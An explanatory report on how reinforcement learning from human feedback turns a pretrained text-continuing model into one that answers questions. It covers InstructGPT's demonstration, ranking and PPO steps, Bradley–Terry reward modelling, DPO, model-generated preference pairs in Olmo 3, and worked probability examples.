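# Reinforcement learning from human rankings: how it turns a text-continuing model into one that answers questions

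## What a model trained on web text does with a question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its writing. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train one on a very large collection of web pages, books and code, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering questions. The developers then have people rank several of the model's outputs and use the rankings to make the preferred kind of output more probable. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind of training.

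*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the term base model for a model that has been pretrained but not yet trained on example responses or human preferences. The prompt is the text a person gives the model, and the completion is the text the model produces after it. The way a base model is pretrained explains why it so often fails to answer a plain question.

### Predicting the next token

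Language models read and write tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with a model whose vocabulary holds 50,257 of them. Given any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

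P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

To generate a completion, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is called sampling, and it can produce quite different completions from the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, which raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power of one over the temperature. If one token is twice as probable as another at a temperature of 1, it is about 2.7 times as probable at 0.7 and about a thousand times at 0.1. At very low temperatures, the model therefore writes almost the same thing every time.

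The model continues the prompt as if it were the beginning of a document, and nothing in this procedure marks a question as a request.

### One question in four documents

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" appears in many kinds of web document, and only some of them follow it with the answer, Canberra. The table lists four kinds, with invented figures for how probable each is, given the question, and how often an answer comes next.

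| Document | What might come next | Probability of the document | Chance that an answer comes next | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz list | "What is the capital of Canada?" | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Forum thread | "Settle an argument, my brother swears it's Sydney." | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| FAQ page | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| Homework sheet | A blank line, then "2. Name Australia's longest river." | 25% | 8% | 2% |

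The products add up to 25%, so on these figures the model answers one time in four. This counts any reply that responds to the question, including wrong ones such as "Sydney", which are common in web forums.

A real model has no such list of document types, only its next-token probabilities. However, these have to roughly match the result of the sum, because the training text contained all four kinds of page and the bare question does little to distinguish them. More text would help. For example, putting "Frequently asked questions" above the question makes both the FAQ page and the answer far more probable.

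Better pretraining brings a base model closer to the frequencies in its training text. For each token in that text, pretraining computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. If answers follow the question a quarter of the time, a perfect predictor of the web would also answer only a quarter of the time. If we count only the choice between answering and carrying on with something else, a model that gives answers a probability of 25% has an average loss of 0.56 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that gives them 95%, which is much closer to what anyone typing the question wants, has an average loss of 2.26, so further pretraining would push it back towards 25%.

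In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues call the next-token objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, calls the two tasks "very different" in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

### What base models actually write

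*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four things that untuned models do with a request. They repeat the question, add further questions, supply more context around the question, or answer it in a way that people do not like, for instance incoherently or with little useful information. Lin and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since no part of the training taught the models to respond to users.

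Outputs from GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI released in 2020, include examples of most of these. Ouyang and colleagues gave it a short program and asked what a certain list in the code was for. It wrote four multiple-choice options, labelled A to D, and did not pick one. When they asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote a page of questions and answers about socks and enlightenment. Sometimes it did answer directly, as when it was asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball and falsely said that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Jurafsky and Martin reprint two more failures from the same line of work. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, a model wrote a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Given "Translate to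 French: The small dog", it continued the sentence in English, with the dog crossing the road.

These examples are good evidence of how the model fails, but not of how often. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate certain behaviours, though they did not select among the outputs. They report that GPT-3 answers the question about the code roughly half the time, as one would expect if some sampled continuations read like a multiple-choice exam and others like a tutorial. They also gave GPT-3 the questions without any framing that would have made an answer the natural continuation. Lin and colleagues find that putting a request in even a simple template consistently gets base models to respond.

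Newer base models still do this, at least some of the time. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) reports tests of a small base model that the French company Mistral released in December 2025. Given the prompt "List three causes of World War I.", the model produced the text that surrounds an answer on a homework-help website: a user name and ID number, the time of posting, a heading that announced one answer, and the name of the person who had supplied it. It did not list any causes. The staff ran the model at a temperature of 0.1, so this output was close to the single most probable continuation. The low temperature also helps explain why the model sometimes got stuck in a loop, producing variations on one question indefinitely. Once a text has repeated itself a few times, another repetition is the most probable next step, and at 0.1 the sampling almost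 never takes a less probable one.

Other recent base models come much closer to answering. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a 2026 lecture, uses the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was" on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. The completion correctly begins with George W. Bush, but then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a further-trained version of the same model, gives Bush's name and his dates in office. The prompt is an easy one, since the obvious way to continue the sentence is also the answer. The lecture attributes the greater flexibility of recent base models to better mixtures of training data and to mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text. Developers now often include question-and-answer material in that data, so base models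 trained only on ordinary web pages are less common than they were.

### Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning

The recipe that Ouyang and colleagues applied to GPT-3 has three steps. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

1. **Demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on them. This set covered about 13,000 prompts.
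2. **Rankings.** The contractors then ranked between four and nine completions of the same prompt from best to worst, for about 33,000 prompts. On these rankings the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a completion and produces a single number, higher for the kinds of completion that people ranked higher.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model wrote completions for about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring completions more probable. This step needed no new human labels.

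A rater (many papers say labeler or annotator) is a person who ranks or compares completions. The reward is the number that the reward model assigns. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities that the model already computes. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, each round consisted of one prompt, one completion and one reward.

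This report uses "demonstration tuning" for the first step, which papers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT). As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model still learns to predict the next token, with the same loss as in pretraining. Only the text changes, and every document now contains a request followed by a response. In the terms of the table above, this is like training the model on a web made up entirely of FAQ pages, so answers become more probable. A good part of the change from continuing text to answering questions may therefore happen before raters rank any responses.

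*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) names several faults in training on demonstrations alone. The loss doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as the choice of one synonym over another. It also pushes the model to imitate all the demonstrations, including the bad ones. And during training the model always predicts the next token of a text that a human wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, which can make the quality worse. Raters rank whole completions that the model itself produced, so rankings can address all of these faults, provided that the raters notice the errors. Ranking is also easier than writing demonstrations, since a person can prefer one of two explanations of malaria without being able to write either.

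"Answering" here includes doing what a prompt asks, such as writing a story. Only 12.4% of the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI were open-ended questions, while 45.6% were requests to generate some piece of text. Customers did not often send plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, presumably because they had found that it did not follow them, so the researchers had to ask the contractors to write prompts as well to start the process.

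The method is older than its use on questions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. With 900, collected in less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips without anyone writing a scoring rule for them. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to pretrained language models in 2019. After 5,000 comparisons, their model continued passages from books in a more cheerful or more vivid style, and raters preferred the result to the untuned model's 86% of the time. This model still continued documents, but in the way raters liked, so the method is not specific to answering questions. The summarisation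 models they trained with 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the source. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained on demonstrations alone. InstructGPT extended the procedure from a single task to nearly anything customers typed, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that these models had become the default on the company's API, the service through which developers use its models.

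## How rankings become a numerical reward

The second step of the InstructGPT recipe uses people's rankings of small sets of texts to train a network that can score any text.

### From one ranking to six pairs

Suppose a model has written four completions for "What is the capital of Australia?" One correctly names Canberra, one names Sydney, one continues like a forum thread, and one lists more quiz questions. In the interface that Ouyang and colleagues built, the rater first looks at each completion on its own, scores its quality from 1 to 7, and ticks yes or no for a list of faults, such as failing to follow the instruction or giving harmful advice. The rater then ranks all the completions from best to worst. The researchers encouraged ties between completions of similar quality.

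If the rater puts them in the order above, this one ranking settles six comparisons: Canberra beats the other three, Sydney beats the chatter and the quiz questions, and the chatter beats the quiz questions. K completions give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four completions give 6 and nine give 36. The researchers asked for rankings instead of single comparisons because a rater who has already ranked eight completions can add eight pairs by placing one more. The 33,207 prompts in the training set gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers dropped the ties.

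The four completions in this example are closer to what raters would have seen from a base model. Most of the completions that InstructGPT's raters saw came from models already tuned on demonstrations, and some came from models further along in training. Such models rarely respond to a question with forum chatter, so the raters must mostly have compared one answer with another.

### The raters and their instructions

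OpenAI found its contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It screened candidates by checking how often they agreed with its researchers on rankings and on which texts were sensitive, with a rough cutoff at 75% agreement. Of the nineteen contractors who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

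The contractors wrote most of the prompts for the first step of training, but customers supplied most of the prompts for the other two.

| Step | Training prompts | Written by contractors | Submitted by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

The person ranking the completions was therefore usually not the person who had written the prompt. OpenAI told raters to infer what the writer wanted, and to skip the prompt if this was very unclear. It did not specifically tell them to prefer answers. About 15% of the ranked prompts were in a continuation style, like the opening of a story, for which the best completion continues the text. But someone who writes a plain question nearly always wants an answer.

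OpenAI gave raters different priorities for training and testing. When labelling the training data, they were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they were to treat truthfulness and harmlessness as more important for most tasks. They could still prefer an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

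Ouyang and colleagues explain that the final criteria are what they care about. Putting them first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, which raised design questions they left for later. A model trained this way might also start refusing innocent requests. The reward model therefore learned from a different set of priorities than the one raters used to judge the finished system. For the question about Australia, Canberra comes first either way, but the order of the other completions could change. A rater who puts helpfulness first may place "Sydney" above a list of quiz questions because it at least tries to answer the question, while a rater who puts truthfulness first may reverse them because the quiz questions don't state anything false.

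### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from pairs to numbers, the researchers assume that every completion has a reward r, and that the difference between two rewards determines how often raters prefer one completion to the other. This assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and larger differences bring the probability closer to 100%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the same formula as e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)). Each completion has a weight of e^r, and its chance of winning is its share of their total weight.

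The preference odds are how many times more often raters choose one completion than the other. They equal e raised to the difference between the two completions' rewards. Suppose the correct answer has a reward of 2, the wrong answer 0, the forum chatter −0.5 and the further questions −1. The six pairs then have the following odds.

| Pair | Difference in reward | First one wins | Preference odds |
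|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer against more questions | 3 | 95.3% | 20.1 |
| Correct answer against forum chatter | 2.5 | 92.4% | 12.2 |
| Correct answer against wrong answer | 2 | 88.1% | 7.4 |
| Wrong answer against more questions | 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 |
| Wrong answer against forum chatter | 0.5 | 62.2% | 1.6 |
| Forum chatter against more questions | 0.5 | 62.2% | 1.6 |

Because the differences add up, the odds multiply. The correct answer beats the wrong one at odds of 7.4 to 1, and the wrong one beats the further questions at 2.7 to 1, which together give the 20.1 in the first row. The model can therefore predict the result of a comparison no rater has made, as long as raters' preferences fit on a single scale.

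The percentages depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to all four rewards would leave every percentage unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

### Fitting the reward model

Nobody writes the rewards down, so a network has to learn them from the pairs. Ouyang and colleagues took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and replaced its last layer, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, with one that produces a single number. They used this reward model even when training the language model with 175 billion parameters, because training a reward model that large was unstable.

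The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the rater's actual choice. If w is the completion the rater preferred and l is the other one:

loss = −ln σ(r(w) − r(l))

A network that gives every completion the same reward has a loss of 0.69 nats per pair, the same as guessing. The average loss over the six pairs falls to 0.25 with the rewards in the table and a rater who ranks the completions in the expected order. If a rater preferred the list of questions to the correct answer, the loss for that pair would be 3.05.

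Training adjusts the rewards to lower this loss. Each pair pushes the reward of the rater's choice up relative to the other reward. The size of the push is one minus the probability that the network gave to that choice, so less expected choices produce larger pushes. When the two rewards are equal, the push is 0.5. When they already differ by 3, the push is only 0.05 if the rater chooses the answer with the higher reward, but 0.95 in the opposite direction if the rater chooses the other answer. The pushes cancel out once the predicted probabilities match how often raters make each choice. If raters choose correct answers over wrong ones 88% of the time, the difference in reward settles at about 2.

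In practice, most comparisons had a single rater, to save money, and the network never gets a hundred votes on one pair. The 88% has to come from many different prompts on which some rater compared a correct answer with a wrong one. A difference in reward therefore reflects how consistently raters favoured one kind of text over another, and may be a poor measure of how much better any of them thought it was. For its Llama 2 models, Meta tried to capture the strength of each preference as well. According to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Meta's raters marked each preference on a four-degree scale, and an extra margin in the loss trained the reward model to put the rewards of two completions further apart when the marked difference was greater.

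At first, Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset. The reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it memorised the training examples and did worse on new ones. The pairs from one ranking overlap too much to serve as separate examples. Four completions give six pairs and can be ranked in only 24 ways, whereas six independent comparisons have 64 possible outcomes. Nine completions give 36 pairs and can be ranked in 362,880 ways, whereas 36 independent comparisons have about 69 billion possible outcomes. Shuffling also means that, in a single pass, each of the nine completions is used in eight separate updates.

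They instead treated all the pairs from a prompt as one training example and averaged the loss over them. The network then computes each completion's reward once and uses it in all of that completion's pairs. This stopped the overfitting and took much less computation. The averaging also keeps a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as a prompt with 6.

### How well the scores predict raters

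The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, where random choices would give 50%. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same two suppliers, without a screening test, and kept their labels out of the training data. This second group agreed slightly more often, on 77.3% of comparisons. In Stiennon and colleagues' study of summaries, even the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

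To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues split their training raters into five groups. They trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters they had not been trained on, and 72.4% of those made by raters they had been trained on. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned is common to these raters. But all the raters had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of a wider public.

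The reward model, whose score steers all the later training, has an accuracy of about 70%. No model could have come close to 100%, because the raters themselves disagreed. If two raters judge independently, differ only by chance and agree 72.6% of the time, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match an individual rater between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if some pairs are pure toss-ups and everyone agrees on the rest, and the higher one if all pairs are equally contentious. The reward model was therefore at most about 12 points short of the best possible accuracy, and perhaps hardly short at all. These figures come mostly from comparing answers with other answers. Telling an answer from a page of quiz questions is presumably much easier for both the raters and the reward model.

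### DPO: the same pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the pairs. It needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to write new completions during training.

The derivation starts from the goal of the reinforcement learning step, which is a high average reward minus a penalty for departing from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was after demonstration tuning. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and a coefficient β sets its weight. The best possible policy under this goal multiplies the reference model's probability for each completion by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues turned this relation around. If π is the trained policy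 and π_ref the reference model, then the reward for which π is the best policy must be

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt x

The constant contains a sum over every possible completion y, which is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Putting this reward into the loss from before gives the DPO loss:

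loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − β ln(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)))

The reward of a completion is now β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since training began. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every reward is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. To reach the 95.3% probability that Canberra is preferred to more questions, the difference between their rewards has to grow to 3. With β at 1, the ratio between the two completions' probabilities must become 20 times what it was in the reference model. With β at 0.5, it must become about 400 times as large, so a smaller β allows a larger shift from the reference model.

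Each update makes the preferred completion more probable and the rejected one less so. Pairs that the model gets wrong get more weight, and when Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two completions, so it can also fall when both become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops more. The lost probability then goes to completions that nobody compared.

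The same substitution works for whole rankings. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all four completions, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. With the rewards in the example, these choices have probabilities of 79%, 51% and 62%, so a rater would produce the expected order about a quarter of the time.

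In tests on summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning with a reward model. DPO is also much simpler to run, and developers of open models soon adopted it.

### Who makes the comparisons now

This mathematics doesn't require a person to choose the winner. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still presents human annotators as the standard case, but in *Olmo 3*, one of the most detailed recent training reports, people don't rank any of the pairs.

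Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a DPO dataset with 200,000 prompts for the version that reasons at length before it answers. For each prompt, the preferred completion comes from Qwen3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected one comes from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. The larger model's completion counts as the better one without anyone comparing the two texts.

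The version for ordinary conversation uses 259,922 prompts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks these down into 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen models, 125,000 in which a GPT model from OpenAI judged completions from several models, and 10,000 in which the completions differ only in the last turn of a longer conversation. In these last pairs, too, a stronger model wrote the preferred text and a weaker one wrote the rejected text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, programs check the answers to maths and coding problems, but for open-ended chat, Qwen3 32B scores each response between 0 and 1.

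The idea behind the Qwen pairs is that the contrast between two completions matters more than the quality of either. An experiment in *Olmo 3* supports this. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks after demonstration tuning. Further tuning on the larger Qwen model's completions lowered the average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same completions, paired with the smaller model's, raised it to 72.9. Contrast also mattered for the GPT-judged pairs. The first attempt brought no gains, probably because nearly all the completions came from strong models and were too similar in quality. The researchers then included completions from weak models in every set and used the worst one as the rejected completion.

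This shortcut does not always work so well. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used pairs from five combinations of a strong and a weak model to train an earlier Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The pairs raised its benchmark score by 0.55 points on average, while a mixed preference dataset designed for a small Olmo 2 model raised it by 3.18. The Olmo 3 team also got better results from combining the Qwen pairs with the judged ones than from using either alone.

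Cost is a major reason for using models to judge responses. *Tülu 3*, a post from the newsletter Interconnects about an earlier set of Ai2 models, says open research groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a model to score responses for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, partly to reduce annotation costs, though it does not aim to replace human judgements entirely. Some projects use both human and model labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), models labelled pairs using almost the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight already labelled examples.

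How closely such labels match human ones depends on the material. On 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time and with models at about the same rate or higher. Models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which makes them more consistent than InstructGPT's raters, but they could be making the same mistakes. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found substantial differences between human and model judges of long answers with citations. In some cases the models seemed to respond to superficial features such as an answer's length or the year of a cited work.

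People still supply comparisons for some purposes. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected judgements from two to six people per prompt on whether responses leaked sensitive information, and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences between research reports as its main training signal. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users of chat products increasingly provide labels by choosing between two responses. Companies that run such products have human comparisons that Ai2 lacks, so the Olmo 3 recipe is weak evidence about how they train their models.

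Human preferences probably still reach Olmo 3 indirectly, through the models that write and judge its training data. However, the Qwen models that generated half of its conversational pairs had already been trained to respond to users, so both completions in such a pair will usually be answers. A model can learn from these pairs which answer is better, but little about answering instead of continuing the text.

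## How the reward raises the probability of answers

The reward model only scores completions. The third step of the InstructGPT recipe uses those scores to change how often the language model produces each kind of completion.

Suppose that before this step the model follows "What is the capital of Australia?" with more quiz questions 60% of the time, forum chatter 20% of the time, a wrong answer 5% of the time and the correct answer 15% of the time. Its answering rate, the share of completions that answer the question, correctly or not, is 20%. These figures are invented to suit a base model. A model already tuned on demonstrations would start with a much higher answering rate, but the arithmetic is the same. As in the earlier example, the reward is 2 for the correct answer, 0 for the wrong one, −0.5 for the chatter and −1 for more questions.

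### The objective and its optimum

The objective is the one behind DPO, a high average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

J(π) = average reward of the policy's completions − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which each completion's probability has changed, weighted by how often the policy now writes that completion. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the policy always gave the correct answer, the divergence would be ln(1/0.15), or 1.90 nats.

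Without the penalty, the best policy would always write the highest-scoring completion. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, since any probability left on the second-best completion lowers the average reward.

The penalty changes the solution. Both parts of the objective are averages over the policy's completions, so they fit into one sum:

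J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

The products π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting this into the sum gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

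With β at 1, Z is 1.50 in the example, so the highest possible value of the objective is ln 1.50, or 0.41. An unchanged model would get −0.40, which is its average reward. A model that always gave the correct answer would get 0.10, which is its reward of 2 minus its KL divergence of 1.90. The optimum has a lower average reward, 1.29, but its KL divergence is only 0.88.

### The same result in odds

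Z is the same for all completions of a prompt, so it drops out when we compare two of them:

new odds = old odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a rater prefers one completion to another are e raised to the difference in their rewards. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) turns the rewards into a distribution of human preferences, in which each completion has a share proportional to e^r. It proves that the optimum multiplies the reference model by this distribution raised to the power 1/β. The proof assumes that the reward model is accurate and that raters behave as Bradley–Terry assumes.

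At first, the model is four times as likely to write more questions as to give the correct answer, so the starting odds of the correct answer are 0.25. Raters prefer the correct answer at odds of 20.1 to 1. With β at 1, the new odds are 0.25 × 20.1, or about 5 to 1. Setting β to 0.5 squares the preference odds, which makes the new odds about 101 to 1.

| | Before training | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
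|---|---|---|---|---|
| More quiz questions | 60% | 37.2% | 14.7% | 1.0% |
| Forum chatter | 20% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| Wrong answer | 5% | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| Correct answer | 15% | 41.7% | 73.9% | 97.6% |
| Answering rate | 20% | 46.8% | 77.2% | 98.2% |
| KL divergence in nats | 0 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 1.75 |

The probability of the correct answer rises to 74% when β is 1 and to 98% when β is 0.5. The calculation has no term for answering questions. The model answers more often because raters gave the correct answer a high reward, and it would answer less often if they had preferred quiz questions.

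A completion can win most of its comparisons and still become less probable, as the wrong answer does here. Raters prefer the wrong answer to both the chatter and the questions, and when β is 1, its odds relative to the questions improve from 1 to 12 to about 1 to 4.4. But its probability falls from 5% to 3.3% because the correct answer takes up so much of the total probability. A completion becomes more probable only if its reward is above β ln Z, which is 0.41 here.

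### One update at a time

Nobody can calculate π* for a real model, because Z, which cancels out in DPO, is a sum over every possible completion. Even for completions of twenty tokens, that sum would have about 10^94 terms. The training software also can't trace the reward back through the language model to compute a gradient for the weights, as it does with the loss in pretraining. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reward model works on finished text, and that sampling the tokens in that text is not a differentiable operation.

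Policy-gradient methods get around this by trial and error. The model writes a completion, the reward model scores it, and the software compares the score with a baseline, such as the average reward. If the score is above the baseline, the update makes the completion more probable, and if it is below, less probable:

change in weights = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of ln π(y)

In the example, the baseline starts at −0.4. To keep the numbers simple, the model has only one adjustable score for each of the four completions, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the model writes the correct answer, the reward is 2.4 above the baseline, and one update raises the probability of that answer from 15% to 19.5%. If it writes more quiz questions, the reward is 0.6 below the baseline, and one update lowers the probability of more questions from 60% to 59.2%. The combined probability of the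 other three completions rises by the same 0.8 percentage points.

The software applies the penalty by replacing the reward r(y) with r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so a completion loses some of its reward as it becomes more probable than it was at the start. With β at 1, the correct answer's reward has fallen from 2 to 0.41 by the time its probability reaches 74%. The completion that continues with more quiz questions has become less probable, which has raised its adjusted reward from −1 to 0.41. The other two completions also have an adjusted reward of 0.41. No completion is now better than the baseline, so the updates stop changing the probabilities.

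A real language model uses the same billions of weights for all its completions, so an update that makes "Canberra" more probable after this question will probably also make answers more probable after other questions. This is how a few tens of thousands of prompts can change the model's behaviour in general. But each reward applies to a whole completion. The logarithm of the completion's probability is a sum over its tokens, and the reward pushes all of them in the same direction, including those that had nothing to do with the score. These accidental pushes average out only over many completions.

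OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method it had introduced in 2017. PPO usually trains an additional network to predict the reward from the prompt and the text so far, and uses this prediction as the baseline. It also makes several updates from each batch of completions. After the first update, the policy differs slightly from the one that wrote the batch, so PPO divides each token's current probability by its probability at the time of writing. Once this ratio has moved away from 1 by more than a set amount, often 20%, in the direction that the reward favours, PPO gives no further incentive to move it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this works as an implicit penalty on the distance from a recent version of the policy, while the explicit KL penalty applies to the distance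 from the starting model.

PPO is hard to use even with these safeguards. When Mukobi and colleagues tried different training settings on models with 7 billion parameters, the loss exploded in 37% of their PPO runs, and the reward increased in only 15%. They had adapted an open-source implementation and spent months tuning it, so a laboratory with its own well-tested code might do better. Once they found good settings, training reliably improved the average reward across 20 random seeds.

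### Choosing the best of several completions

The reward model can also raise the share of answers without any change to the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n completions, and the software returns the one with the highest reward. If the answering rate is 20% and every answer scores higher than every other kind of completion, the result is an answer unless all n attempts fail:

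P(answer) = 1 − 0.8^n

Best of 4 gives an answer 59% of the time, and best of 16 gives one 97% of the time. The probability of the correct answer rises from 15% to 48% with best of 4 and to 93% with best of 16.

If no two completions have the same reward, the KL divergence of best of n from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for best of 4 and 1.84 for best of 16. It grows slowly, reaching only about 10 nats for best of 60,000. But best of n requires generating n completions for every question, whereas reinforcement learning does its extra computation once, during training.

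Jiao and colleagues study a "soft" variant of this method, which draws one of the n completions at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/β), instead of always taking the top one. They show that if the rewards are bounded, the distribution of its results approaches π*, the optimum of the KL objective, as n grows.

Best-of-n selection can also be used for training. In SuperHF, a method proposed by Mukobi and colleagues, the model writes 16 completions, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains on it with the ordinary next-token loss plus a KL penalty, after which the cycle repeats. The reward increased in 85% of SuperHF runs, though training took about six times as long as with PPO. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, the model reached its highest rewards but wrote very similar completions to different prompts, much as the theory of distribution collapse predicts.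 The method's success suggests that reinforcement learning in the strict sense is not essential, since there are several ways to use the reward model's scores to make high-scoring completions more probable.

### Completions the model almost never writes

All these methods work with completions the model already produces. The formula for π* multiplies existing probabilities, so a completion with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Very rare completions are also hard to make more likely in practice, because the model seldom produces them.

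A completion with a probability of 0.001 has a 0.9% chance of appearing among nine samples, the largest number that InstructGPT's raters ranked for one prompt. Raters would hardly ever see this kind of text, so the reward model would have few examples from which to learn its value. If this kind of text were equally rare for every prompt, sampling one completion for each of the 31,144 prompts in the reinforcement learning set would produce about 31 instances. In theory, if the completion's reward were 3 points higher than every other completion's and β were 0.5, its probability should still rise from 0.1% to 29% at the optimum. But a policy-gradient update can reinforce only what the model has written, so training may well end before the model reaches that optimum.

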